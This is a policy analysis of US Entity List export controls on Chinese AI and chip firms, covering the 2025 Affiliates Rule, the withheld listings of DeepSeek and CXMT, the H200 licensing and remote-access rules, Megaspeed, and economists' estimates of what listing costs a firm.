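Zhipu's experience suggests that its listing had a small marginal effect. Thirteen months after BIS listed it, Zhipu had a model that scored better than those of its unlisted Chinese rivals. That result is hard to reconcile with a year's delay relative to those rivals. A delay of a few months, higher costs, or a smaller model than Zhipu would otherwise have trained could easily have gone unnoticed.

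The November reports also show that Zhipu was still exposed to the remote-access rule after its listing. If that rule can delay GLM-5.5, Zhipu was probably still relying on American chips in other countries almost two years after BIS decided that it should not receive American technology. To limit that supply, BIS had to restrict the data centers, which also restricted Moonshot.

The Entity List's marginal effect on Zhipu could grow if Washington licenses more chips for China. Moonshot could then apply to buy Nvidia's H200 under case-by-case review, while Zhipu would still face a presumption of denial. Moonshot's advantage would be small if few licenses were granted or if Beijing discouraged the purchases, as it did with weaker Nvidia chips in 2025, but much larger if laboratories not on the Entity List could buy tens of thousands of H200s while Zhipu waited for Huawei to fill its orders.

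## Subsidiaries, renamed firms and the fifty-percent rule of 2025

In January 2025 BIS had to list Zhipu and nine related companies one by one, because a listing did not automatically apply to a firm's subsidiaries. An unlisted subsidiary could keep buying American goods even if a listed company owned all of it. That September BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to foreign firms owned 50 percent or more by listed parties. The US government suspended the rule six weeks later as part of a trade truce with China.

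### Separate companies

Under the old standard, an exporter had to check whether the buyer was "legally distinct" from the listed party. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) explains that a branch office in the same country was part of the listed company, so the restrictions applied to it even if it used another name. A subsidiary was a separate company, and an American supplier could sell to it as long as the goods weren't going on to the parent. SenseTime's unlisted subsidiaries could buy American goods on these terms.

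The rules left another gap because, with three exceptions, an entry applied only in the country under which BIS had listed it. A listed Chinese company's sales office in Malaysia was therefore not restricted unless BIS also listed the office or the goods were meant for the company in China. This is probably why BIS listed Fudan's Hong Kong company under China, Singapore and Taiwan.

Setting up a new company is cheap and quick, while adding one to the Entity List takes an interagency vote and a published rule. BIS had listed more than 150 Huawei affiliates by August 2020. Huawei still had 131 majority-owned subsidiaries outside the restrictions in the summer of 2025, according to data cited by The Wire China.

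Some unlisted subsidiaries did business that worried the US government. Sayari's *BIS50 Report* (2025), from a company that sells ownership data, describes Harxon, a Chinese satellite-communications firm. Harxon was not on the Entity List, although its majority owner, Beijing BDStar, was. Since Russia's full invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Harxon had sent Russian buyers more than 60 shipments of goods that Western governments particularly want to keep out of Russian weapons.

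### Inspur

BIS listed Inspur Group in March 2023, accusing it of acquiring American goods to support China's military modernization. Inspur was the world's third-largest supplier of data-center servers, and its publicly traded subsidiary had sold nearly $10 billion of goods in 2021, as Freifeld reported for Reuters that month. BIS did not name that subsidiary in the listing.

Reuters' *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units* reports that chip companies had been trying to work out whether they had to stop supplying Inspur's subsidiaries. The Commerce Department said it was reviewing Inspur's entry, but BIS did not list any of the subsidiaries until two years later, on March 25, 2025, when it added six: three in mainland China, two in Hong Kong and one in Taiwan.

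The Bureau of Industry and Security said the six subsidiaries had bought or tried to buy American goods for supercomputer projects serving the Chinese government or military. It set a flat policy of denying them export licenses and gave them a footnote 4 designation. Until then, they could buy any American processors that the country-wide controls allowed. Reuters could not immediately determine whether AMD and Nvidia had kept supplying the subsidiaries.

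BIS did not list Inspur's American affiliate. In August 2023, a few months after the parent's listing, Inspur's server company reported that it owned a distributor called Aivres Systems, which an earlier filing had called Inspur Systems. The server company's next annual report did not mention Aivres, according to a chronology in Asia Times. IANS's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech* (2026), citing a New York Times investigation, reports that the business kept the same California offices and staff.

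From April 2024 to February 2026, the Times found, Aivres's exports of advanced technology to Southeast Asia came to at least $5.6 billion. Computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up over $3 billion of that. The computers served Chinese customers including ByteDance and Alibaba, neither of which was on the Entity List, so much of this trade may have been legal. The Wall Street Journal had earlier reported that some Aivres servers went on to China, and exporting Blackwell chips there requires a license. Nvidia said it does not support diversion and sells to partners that work with it to follow export rules.

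A listed company that changes its name stays on the list, because the entry applies to the legal entity. Zhipu, for example, is still listed despite its newer names, Z.ai and Knowledge Atlas Technology. However, an exporter's screening software can miss a new name, at least until BIS adds it as an alias. The 2025 entry for Inspur's server company has eight aliases, including IEIT Systems and "Wave", a literal translation of the company's Chinese name.

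### Nettrix

BIS listed Sugon in June 2019. That December, about 200 of its former employees set up the server company Nettrix, led by Qin Xiaoning, who had been a Sugon vice president until shortly before, according to Asia Times. Sugon did not appear to own Nettrix. By the end of 2022, Nettrix had more than 100 partners, including Intel and Nvidia. In 2023 it was China's third-largest supplier of servers with graphics processors.

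In August 2024 the New York Times reported that Nettrix had sold servers containing Intel and Nvidia chips to Chinese organizations under American sanctions. All its top executives had come from Sugon and worked in a complex that Sugon also used. Nettrix denied helping Sugon get around the restrictions and said its sales broke no rules. Sugon said it did business with Nettrix but had no shareholding ties to it.

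The shared staff and premises are strong evidence of a close relationship, but they don't prove that Sugon controlled Nettrix, which has never disclosed its shareholders. Former Sugon employees also had an obvious commercial reason to start a new company, because it could buy the Intel chips that Sugon no longer could.

Sugon had also sold its 30 percent stake in another server maker, Suma, in July 2019, a month after being listed. The buyer's legal representative was Nie Hua, a longtime Sugon executive.

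BIS listed Nettrix and Suma in March 2025, on the same day as the Inspur subsidiaries and more than five years after Nettrix opened. It cited their work on China's exascale computers and their manufacturing for Sugon, rather than shared ownership. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* describes a newer server firm, Changkuai, which may be a similar case. Ten of its patent applications name the same three people, who also appear on patents from both Sugon and Nettrix.

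### How the rule worked

The Affiliates Rule took effect on September 29, 2025. BIS adopted the rule's 50 percent test from the Treasury, which had long applied it to firms owned by sanctioned people and companies.

Under the fifty-percent rule, if a listed party owns at least half of a buyer, the buyer faces the same license requirement as that owner. If several listed parties own shares in the buyer, exporters add their stakes together. Once the rule applies to a company, it also applies to any foreign company in which that company owns at least half, and so on down the chain.

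If a buyer's listed owners face different terms, the strictest terms apply to the buyer, even if the owner facing them has the smallest stake. Footnote designations also pass down to the buyer, so a factory in Taiwan could need a license to make chips for a firm half-owned by Huawei.

A listed party's stake of less than 50 percent in a company does not trigger the license requirement, but a significant minority stake and shared directors are both warning signs that the exporter must investigate. BIS can still list such a company by name, and it asked for public comments on whether to set the threshold below 50 percent.

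If the exporter knows that a listed party owns part of the buyer but can't find out how much, it must determine the size of the stake, obtain a license or find an exception that applies before it ships. A license application must name the listed owners and explain what the exporter did to establish their shares. If the exporter ships without taking any of these steps and the shipment turns out to have needed a license, BIS may treat the decision to ship as evidence that the exporter knew of the violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Adopts 50% “Affiliates Rule”*. An exporter that knew of no listed owner can also be liable, although its ignorance may reduce the penalty.

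Two hypothetical examples show how a few percentage points of ownership can matter a great deal. In the first, a shipbuilder and a radar maker, both listed, invest in an unlisted robot maker. The shipbuilder's listing requires a license for all items subject to the EAR, and applications face a presumption of denial. The radar maker's listing requires a license only for the more sensitive items on the Commerce Control List, and applications are reviewed case by case. In the second, a listed server maker owns most of a subsidiary and then sells part of its stake to an unlisted investor.

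| Buyer | Owners | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robot maker | Shipbuilder 30%, radar maker 25%, unlisted investors 45% | 30 + 25 = 55%, so the shipbuilder's terms apply |
| Robot maker's software subsidiary | Robot maker 60%, its founders 40% | 60%, so the shipbuilder's terms apply here too |
| Server maker's subsidiary before the sale | Server maker 51%, unlisted investors 49% | 51%, so the server maker's terms apply |
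| The same subsidiary after the sale | Server maker 49%, unlisted investors 51% | 49%, so the rule does not apply, but the stake is a warning sign |

Neither listed investor's stake would have brought the robot maker under the rule on its own, but their combined 55 percent does. The robot maker's software subsidiary, of which it owns 60 percent, is also covered, because BIS checks at each step whether companies already under the restrictions own at least half of the next one. It does not multiply the stakes, which would give the investors a combined interest of only 33 percent in the subsidiary.

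The server maker can take its subsidiary outside the rule by selling 2 percent of it. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the rule depends on ownership, not control, so the server maker could keep the right to appoint the subsidiary's directors. The subsidiary would still be covered only if another listed party owned 1 percent or more of it.

### Twenty thousand companies

The most widely used estimate of the rule's reach comes from WireScreen (2025), a company that maps the ownership of Chinese businesses. It traced the shareholdings of the roughly 1,300 Chinese parties on the Entity List through its database as of October 18, 2025, and found more than 20,000 firms in which those parties, alone or together, owned at least half.

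The number of working businesses affected was smaller, perhaps much smaller, because the total includes companies that had closed or lost their registration. It also seems to include affiliates of parties on two other lists the rule covered, those of military end users and of certain people and firms under Treasury sanctions. Only about a third of the listed companies had an active subsidiary above the threshold, so the additions were concentrated in a few hundred corporate groups. WireScreen sells the kind of data exporters would need to comply with the rule, so it had a reason to publish the largest number it could defend.

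BIS expected the rule to produce only 245 more license applications a year, about one for every 80 companies in WireScreen's count. Many of these companies probably bought nothing American. Others would have lost their suppliers without an application, since suppliers have little reason to apply for a license that BIS will probably refuse.

A Kharon analysis cited in The Sun's *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries* found that listed parties had hundreds of subsidiaries in the European Union and Britain. Nexperia was one of the European companies affected.

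### Nexperia

Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, makes simple components such as diodes and transistors, which carmakers use in very large numbers. Its sole owner, the Chinese company Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024, so the Affiliates Rule applied to Nexperia automatically. BIS's temporary license for many sales to such affiliates in allied countries would have protected Nexperia's Dutch business for about 60 days.

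American officials had warned the Dutch government in June 2025 that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to win an exemption, as court documents later showed. On September 30, a day after the rule took effect, the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 emergency law to gain the power to block the company's decisions. The Dutch government cited serious management failings at Nexperia and denied acting at the United States' request. A week later, an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive.

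On October 4 China stopped Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting. A plant in Dongguan packaged and tested most of the company's chips, so carmakers soon faced shortages, and Honda cut production in North America. China began allowing exports for civilian use after the trade truce, and the Dutch government suspended its order on November 19. Nexperia's European and Chinese operations continued their own dispute over control and supplies.

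The rule was only one cause, because the Dutch government also had its own concerns about the chief executive. But the rule made Nexperia's ownership an immediate problem for the company's suppliers, and the American warning in June shows that both governments had expected the problem.

### The rare-earth controls and Busan

On October 9, ten days after the Affiliates Rule took effect, China announced much wider export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and chip-making equipment, whose processing it dominates. Foreign manufacturers would need a Chinese license to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. This was China's version of the American *de minimis* rule, with a far lower threshold. Other measures announced that day covered batteries, industrial diamonds and rare-earth technology.

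President Donald Trump responded by threatening an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods. Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping then met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30. China agreed to suspend the October 9 controls for a year, and the United States agreed to do the same with the Affiliates Rule. The deal also covered tariffs and port fees.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the rule on November 10, 2025, and scheduled it to return automatically a year later (Federal Register, 2025). The suspension was part of a wider pause in new restrictions on Chinese companies. In November 2026, BIS extended it to January 10, 2027, without giving a reason. During the suspension, the old "legally distinct" standard applies again.

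### Did the rule cause the rare-earth controls?

On October 12 China's Commerce Ministry blamed Washington, citing a series of American measures since trade talks in Madrid the previous month, including a rule that it said affected thousands of Chinese companies. The Chinese controls also had a 50 percent test. Beijing would in principle refuse licenses for companies on its blacklists and for firms those companies owned by half or more. Chinese officials very likely had the new American rule in mind when they wrote that clause, although the Treasury's much older rule could also have been the model.

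But ten days is very little time to prepare such a large package, with detailed technical specifications for several industries, and eight of those days were a public holiday in China. China had also been tightening its control of rare earths since well before the rule. In April 2025 it started requiring licenses for seven of them in response to American tariffs.

Officials probably had most of the package ready and were waiting for a reason to use it. Washington seems to have done the same with its own rule, whose docket number contains the date May 9, 2025, more than four months before publication. Geopolitechs' *The Strange Timing and Far-Reaching Impact of the “50%Trade Blacklist Expanding Rule”* pointed out at once that BIS had issued it at an odd time. The two governments were preparing for a meeting between their leaders, and each had an interest in arriving with something to bargain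 with.

The rule was one of several recent grievances for Beijing. BIS had listed 23 Chinese entities in September, and new American port fees on Chinese ships were due to start on October 14. The exchange at Busan shows that Beijing wanted the rule gone, but governments often trade concessions on unrelated measures.

The rule therefore probably affected when China expanded its rare-earth controls and may have made them somewhat broader. China would very likely have expanded them at some point anyway. Critics can fairly say that the rule gave Beijing an occasion to retaliate, but the claim that it caused the controls is too strong.

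### For and against

BIS has a strong case that the old standard made evasion too easy. "BIS is closing the loopholes," its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said in a statement carried by Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Warns Industry About Added Compliance Obligations for New 50% Rule* (2025). Under the old standard, a listed company could quickly register a new subsidiary, which would remain unrestricted until BIS found and listed it. Under the Affiliates Rule, the restrictions would apply to the subsidiary from the day it opened. Many exporters already had to check ownership to comply with Treasury sanctions.

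Exporters mainly object that they can no longer rely on the list alone. They would have to research the owners of every foreign buyer, often in countries where private companies disclose very little, and could face penalties even for an honest mistake. Large companies can pay for ownership databases. In *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff hopes that BIS will accept the results of an ordinary internet search from small exporters. The firm also asks how BIS would decide an application if BIS couldn't establish the buyer's ownership either.

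The rule also restricts firms that have done nothing wrong. The End-User Review Committee needs specific facts about a company's conduct or the risk it poses to list it by name, but an affiliate faces the same restrictions because of who owns it. The affiliate can ask the committee for an exclusion, which requires a unanimous vote. According to news reports, the rule was expected to affect makers of older chips, aircraft and medical equipment.

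These costs are harder to justify because the rule would not have reached some of the best-known cases of evasion. It would have applied to Harxon, but it would not have automatically covered Inspur Group's main server company in 2023, because the group holds only about a third of the shares. It would also have missed Nettrix, which has no known ownership link to Sugon.

The fifty-percent rule would not have covered Aivres, an American company. The Wall Street Journal put Inspur's stake at 33 percent, and even full ownership would not have mattered because the rule applies only to foreign companies. An American company can also buy chips from Nvidia in the United States without an export license. *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (CBS News, November 2026) reported that at least two of Nvidia's California-based customers had Chinese owners.

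According to Asia Times, BIS guidance from May 2026 requires a license to export advanced AI chips to any company whose ultimate parent is based in China or certain other countries, wherever the company itself is. This requirement applies whether or not the parent is on the Entity List. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, a listed parent's overseas subsidiary can still buy ordinary American servers and most software.

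On balance, the rule would have made evasion harder without stopping determined evaders. It would have helped mainly by making clear to law-abiding suppliers, such as those unsure about Inspur in 2023, that they had to stop selling to majority-owned subsidiaries. It would do less against an AI laboratory, whose most important assets are its researchers and its model files. If the researchers left to start a new company, as Sugon's engineers did, the listed laboratory would not need to own any of it, so BIS would have to find the new company and list it by name. That took more than five years with Nettrix.

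## The truce of 2026 and the listings of November

After the truce that suspended the Affiliates Rule, BIS also stopped adding names to the Entity List. From 2018 to 2024, it added names every 35 days on average, by Koren and Spicher's count. From October 2025 to June 26, 2026, it added none, the longest gap since 2008. At the earlier rate, it would have published about seven rounds of additions in that time.

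The truce was with China, but the pause covered every country. BIS had previously updated the list regularly to keep up with companies that bought American goods for Russia and Iran. In 2019, for example, it listed Tenco Technology for trying to buy American electronics for Iranian weapons, then revised the entry in 2022 and 2024 as the company changed its name. BIS may have held back in 2026 because many such buyers work through China or Hong Kong, and listing them could have upset the truce.

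The next additions to attract wide attention came on November 23, 2026, when BIS listed Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia.

### DeepSeek, CXMT and a hundred others

BIS still had companies to list during the pause. Reuters reported in June 2026 that the interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek, CXMT and more than 100 other companies in 2025, but that the administration had withheld the listings. *美国暂缓将DeepSeek及百余家公司列入贸易黑名单* (2026), a summary of the Reuters report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, adds that at least 75 of the approved Chinese companies worked on advanced chips, chip-making equipment or AI models. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had been trying since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese companies, for fear of raising tensions.

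When Reuters asked about this, BIS did not answer directly but said it used the Entity List and many other tools every day against bad actors (齐, 2026, *美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企*).

The American case against DeepSeek rests mainly on military ties. Stan cites a senior State Department official who told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations. The official also accused the company of trying to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around the chip controls. Specific facts supporting either accusation would easily meet the committee's standard for a listing, and BIS had listed Zhipu on vaguer grounds.

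CXMT makes DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked DRAM chips, and if CXMT learned to make it in volume, the company could ease a shortage that probably limits Huawei's production of AI processors.

Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian responded the day after the Reuters report, accusing the United States of stretching the idea of national security and abusing the Entity List to hold back Chinese companies, according to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026).

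### Was it worth waiting?

The best argument for waiting is that China could do a lot of harm in return. Its rare-earth controls of October 2025 had threatened manufacturers around the world, and American defense, car and chip companies still needed Chinese minerals. Hu Qimu, a Chinese professor quoted by Global Times, called the reported delay a positive signal as relations became more stable.

Hu also argued that listings do little to slow Chinese technology and encourage companies to replace American suppliers. Global Times is a state newspaper, and China would hardly object so strongly to listings that did it no harm. But Hu's argument is fairly convincing for AI laboratories, because Zhipu kept up with its unlisted rivals. The United States therefore probably gave up little by leaving DeepSeek off the list for a year.

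The delay may have mattered more in CXMT's case. A chip factory needs a steady supply of parts, chemicals and service for its machines, and a listing would have covered American goods that the country-wide controls still allowed CXMT to buy.

Koren and Spicher object to the pause itself. Companies that buy for others keep moving their business to new intermediaries, so a list that stops growing covers fewer of the buyers that matter. This is a bigger problem when restricting goods that are easy to resell than when restricting a famous laboratory such as DeepSeek, which can't hide by changing its name.

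The delay has also given DeepSeek and CXMT months to buy whatever they can still get legally, because they have known since June 2026 that the committee approved their listings.

The withheld listings may also have been useful in bargaining, because Washington could publish them if the truce broke down. In 2022 a Chinese company could avoid the Entity List by passing an inspection, if Beijing allowed one, but DeepSeek has no comparable way to remove the threat of being listed. BIS's decision seems to depend more on relations between the two governments than on anything the laboratory does.

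### Case-by-case review for the H200

On January 15, 2026, three months into the pause, BIS made it easier to sell some AI chips to China. Exporters still needed a license, but the agency replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200.

The limit depends partly on a chip's *total processing performance* (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800.

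The exporter must show that the sales won't delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them. Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must also test the chips before they leave the country.

The new policy did not help listed companies, because the exporter has to certify that the Entity List and similar controls do not prohibit the sale.

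The policy also affects renting, which the Entity List does not normally restrict. A Chinese cloud company that buys H200s under the policy must screen its customers and refuse those barred by the part of the regulations that contains the Entity List. Its license application must name remote users that are based in China or have a parent company there. The cloud company might therefore be able to rent these chips to Moonshot, but it would have to refuse Zhipu.

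A rough calculation shows how much this could add to the marginal effect of a listing. If BIS let an unlisted rival of Zhipu buy 20,000 H200s, the rival could perform the roughly 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in GLM-5's main training run in about ten days, assuming the chips ran at 40 percent of each chip's peak speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. A listed laboratory would have to find that computing power elsewhere.

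The January policy thus meant that DeepSeek would lose more if Washington went ahead with the listing it was withholding. BIS expected only about 100 extra applications a year, although a single application can cover a large order.

### The September accusations

On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies issued a public advisory accusing six Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The six included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). BIS did not then add DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba itself to the Entity List.

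Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that in talks that July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers considered it one factor among several.

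The Entity List is poorly suited to stopping distillation. BIS has long held that an American company does not export software by letting a foreigner use it on an American server, as long as the foreigner can't download it and receives no controlled technology. The law firm Wiley describes this position in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A user of Claude or ChatGPT receives answers but does not download the model. On that reading, a listing would not by itself stop DeepSeek from collecting those answers.

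### Lists on both sides

The Entity List pause did not cover every American blacklist. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, the search company Baidu and the carmakers BYD and NIO to its list of Chinese military companies. That list does not ban exports, but China's Commerce Ministry demanded that Washington reverse the additions.

Two weeks later, on June 22, China put ten American entities on its own export control list. Hsiao (2026), in *China places 10 US entities on export control list, restricts dual-use exports*, explains that Chinese exporters may no longer send them dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. No one else may transfer Chinese-origin dual-use goods to them either, a restriction that resembles the American rule on reexports. The timing suggests that China was replying to the Pentagon, although it may have had other reasons.

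China also keeps an Unreliable Entity List, which it can use to stop foreign companies from trading with China or investing there. After the Busan meeting, China suspended for one year its measures against some of the American companies on its two lists. When the United States extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule by two months in November 2026, China extended its own suspensions by the same period. This gave both governments a new January 2027 deadline to bargain over.

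### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that runs data centers with Nvidia chips. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024, after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments (2026). In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company.

The following month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean police carried out an end-use check at the company and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, and no criminal charges against it had been reported when BIS listed it.

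That listing came 17 months after the inspection. The truce may have contributed to the delay, but Megaspeed is not based in China, and BIS may have wanted to wait for the criminal investigation. Public attention probably helped end the delay. EconoTimes reported that the company was still not on the list on November 10, 2026. It was then at the center of a scandal over which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly lost his job. BIS posted the listing on November 23, hours after Nvidia's board brought him back, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

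BIS listed three companies under Singapore (Megaspeed International, Apex Enterprise Solutions and Swiftdata), three under Malaysia (Speedmatrix, MSFusion and PT Megaspeed International) and one under Thailand. Malaysia's trade ministry counts only two of the three listed under Malaysia as Malaysian. PT Megaspeed International is probably Indonesian, since "PT" is the usual prefix for an Indonesian limited company.

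The entries cover all items subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial for license applications. BIS based them only on the risk of diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), which quotes the rule, notes that BIS named no particular chips, sites or unauthorized users.

BIS did not mention Alibaba in the entry for Apex either. The connection comes from news reports, including Telecompaper's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary in chip crackdown*, and from Alibaba's response. Alibaba said Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use all legal means to protect its rights. Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed subsidiary, had separately been reported to operate Nvidia chips for Alibaba in Malaysia.

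Neither connection puts Alibaba on the Entity List. A listing does not extend from a subsidiary to its parent, and the Affiliates Rule would not change that. BIS restricted part of a large Chinese technology group during the truce without listing a company in China, though the sources do not establish that this was its aim.

Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed, so the listing mattered more for Megaspeed's dealings with other suppliers. *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on November 24 Malaysia's trade ministry said every data center operator in Malaysia would be advised not to host the seven listed companies, lease them space or provide them with services. The Entity List does not require Malaysian landlords to turn away listed tenants, but if they follow the advice, Megaspeed could lose the buildings and power it needs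 to run chips it already has.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that investigations there were continuing and that Singapore did not want companies to use it to evade American controls.

### The remote-access rule

Listing Megaspeed did not stop Chinese laboratories from renting American chips from other companies. BIS had dealt with such rentals more generally a few days earlier, in a rule it issued on November 16 that took effect on November 19.

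Renting had been legal because of how BIS defined an export. The agency advised companies in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR. The 2026 rule largely works around that position by restricting the chips that go into the data center.

An exporter now needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center that will give a covered company access to more than 12 million TPP in total. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule applies to direct and indirect access, so a laboratory can't avoid it by renting through a reseller.

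At 15,800 TPP each, about 760 H200s would reach the threshold. At 40 percent of peak speed, they would take roughly nine months to complete GLM-5's main training run. A laboratory that stayed below the threshold could therefore run experiments and serve a modest number of customers, but would struggle to train a large model quickly. It might try to rent smaller amounts from several providers, although training one model across distant sites is much harder than training it in one place.

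The rule also requires a data center's owner or operator to get a license if the data center takes on a large Chinese customer after its chips arrive. Data centers that already had such customers when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to keep serving them. Those that continue without one may lose access to American chips in future. This threat should work well against companies that plan to expand, but less well against those that already have all the chips they want.

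BIS reviews these applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. This exemption could be hard to police, because chips used for these systems can often train a language model too.

The rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers to have a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. BIS also warned that it might respond to evasion by restricting imports from countries that tolerate it and adding the foreign companies involved to the Entity List, so the list could penalize a laboratory's suppliers as well as the laboratory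 itself.

The remote-access rule applies equally to DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu because it depends on where a company is headquartered, not on whether BIS has listed it. A company could not avoid the rule by setting up a subsidiary in Singapore, since the parent would still be in China. The rule can affect the laboratories whose listings Washington withheld or never proposed, and people familiar with Zhipu and Moonshot have already linked it to possible delays in the companies' next models.

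The table compares a listed and an unlisted laboratory in Beijing under the January policy and the November rule.

| Source of American computing power | Unlisted laboratory | Listed laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| H200s bought for a site in China | License needed; case-by-case review if the exporter meets the conditions | License needed; presumption of denial |
| H200s rented from a Chinese cloud company that bought them under the January policy | Possible, but the license application must name the laboratory | The cloud company must keep the laboratory out |
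| H200s bought for the laboratory's own site in Malaysia | License needed; presumption of denial | License needed; presumption of denial |
| More than 12 million TPP rented from an overseas data center | License needed for the chips; case-by-case review | The same requirement, but the listing gives officials another reason to refuse |
| A smaller amount rented overseas | No license needed under the remote-access rule | No license needed under that rule, but a provider may refuse a listed customer |

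Being on the Entity List now makes the clearest difference inside China, where an unlisted laboratory may be able to buy or rent H200s. A laboratory that relies on large overseas data centers, as Moonshot does, gains much less from staying off the list.

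## What economists found when they measured listed firms

BIS has put well over a thousand Chinese organizations on the Entity List, enough for economists to estimate the average effect of being listed. An average is less affected by the luck and special circumstances that make the effect on a single company, such as SenseTime or Zhipu, hard to judge. The estimates conflict. One group of researchers found that listed companies lost around half their revenue, while another found no clear change. Some found that companies filed more patents after being listed, and others found that they filed fewer.

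### Subtracting one change from another

Nearly all these economists use a method called difference-in-differences. They take the change at listed companies and subtract the change at similar unlisted ones over the same period. Suppose two Chinese drone makers each have annual sales of 100 million yuan, and BIS lists one of them.

| | Sales before (million yuan) | Sales three years later | Change |
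|---|---|---|---|
| Listed drone maker | 100 | 110 | +10 |
| Unlisted drone maker | 100 | 140 | +40 |
| Difference | | | −30 |

The listed company grew, but by 30 million yuan less than its competitor. If it would otherwise have grown by the same amount, the listing cost it 30 million yuan a year, or 21 percent of the 140 million it would have had. Anything that affects both companies equally, such as a recession or a country-wide control, cancels out, so the method is well suited to estimating the marginal effect of a listing.

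The comparison is reliable only if the two companies would have grown at the same rate without the listing. Researchers can check whether their growth rates matched before the listing, but not whether they would have kept matching without it. They usually choose comparison companies of similar size, industry or patent history, but BIS does not choose companies at random. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found that companies with more productive workers and larger government subsidies were more likely to be listed. Such companies might have outgrown their competitors anyway, in which case the method would understate the harm.

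### Revenue, jobs and assets

Albertson and colleagues, the MITRE economists, reported the largest losses, using company accounts for 2012 to 2024 from Orbis, a commercial database. They began with 1,227 Chinese names on the list, found some financial data for 660, and had enough to analyze only 149. They reported that listing reduced revenue by 58 percent, employment by 33 percent and total assets by 36 percent.

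These percentages may be too high because of how the researchers measured the changes. Economists often work with the logarithm of revenue, which puts large and small companies on the same scale. A small difference in logarithms is almost the same as a percentage change, but a large one is not. For the two drone makers the difference is ln 110 − ln 140 = −0.24, while the true shortfall is 21 percent. A difference of −0.58 converts to

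e<sup>−0.58</sup> − 1 ≈ −0.44,

or a fall of 44 percent. Albertson and colleagues analyzed logarithms and gave their results as percentages without mentioning a conversion. Their 58 percent could therefore be an unconverted 0.58. They also described the loss of revenue as "on the order of one-half", which fits either reading. The table shows both.

| Measure | Fall as reported | Fall if the reported figure is an unconverted logarithm |
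|---|---|---|
| Intangible assets, such as patents and licenses | 61% | 46% |
| Revenue | 58% | 44% |
| Cash | 51% | 40% |
| Cost of goods sold | 44% | 36% |
| Short-term debts | 42% | 34% |
| Total assets | 36% | 30% |
| Employees | 33% | 28% |

Even the lower figure for revenue is a very large loss. The loss grew from 35 percent in the first year after listing to 82 percent by the fifth (or from 30 to 56 percent, if those figures also need converting). The fifth-year estimate is based only on companies that BIS listed before 2020, so it may not apply to the much larger number that BIS listed later.

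A listing does not stop anyone from buying the company's products, so it does not directly explain such a large fall in sales. Albertson and colleagues suggest that products may have become worse without American parts, that customers may have grown wary, or that companies may not have been able to make enough to fill their orders, but their data cannot separate these causes. The companies seem to have treated the shock as temporary at first, since they spent their cash reserves while keeping their buildings and machinery, and cut staff more slowly than sales fell.

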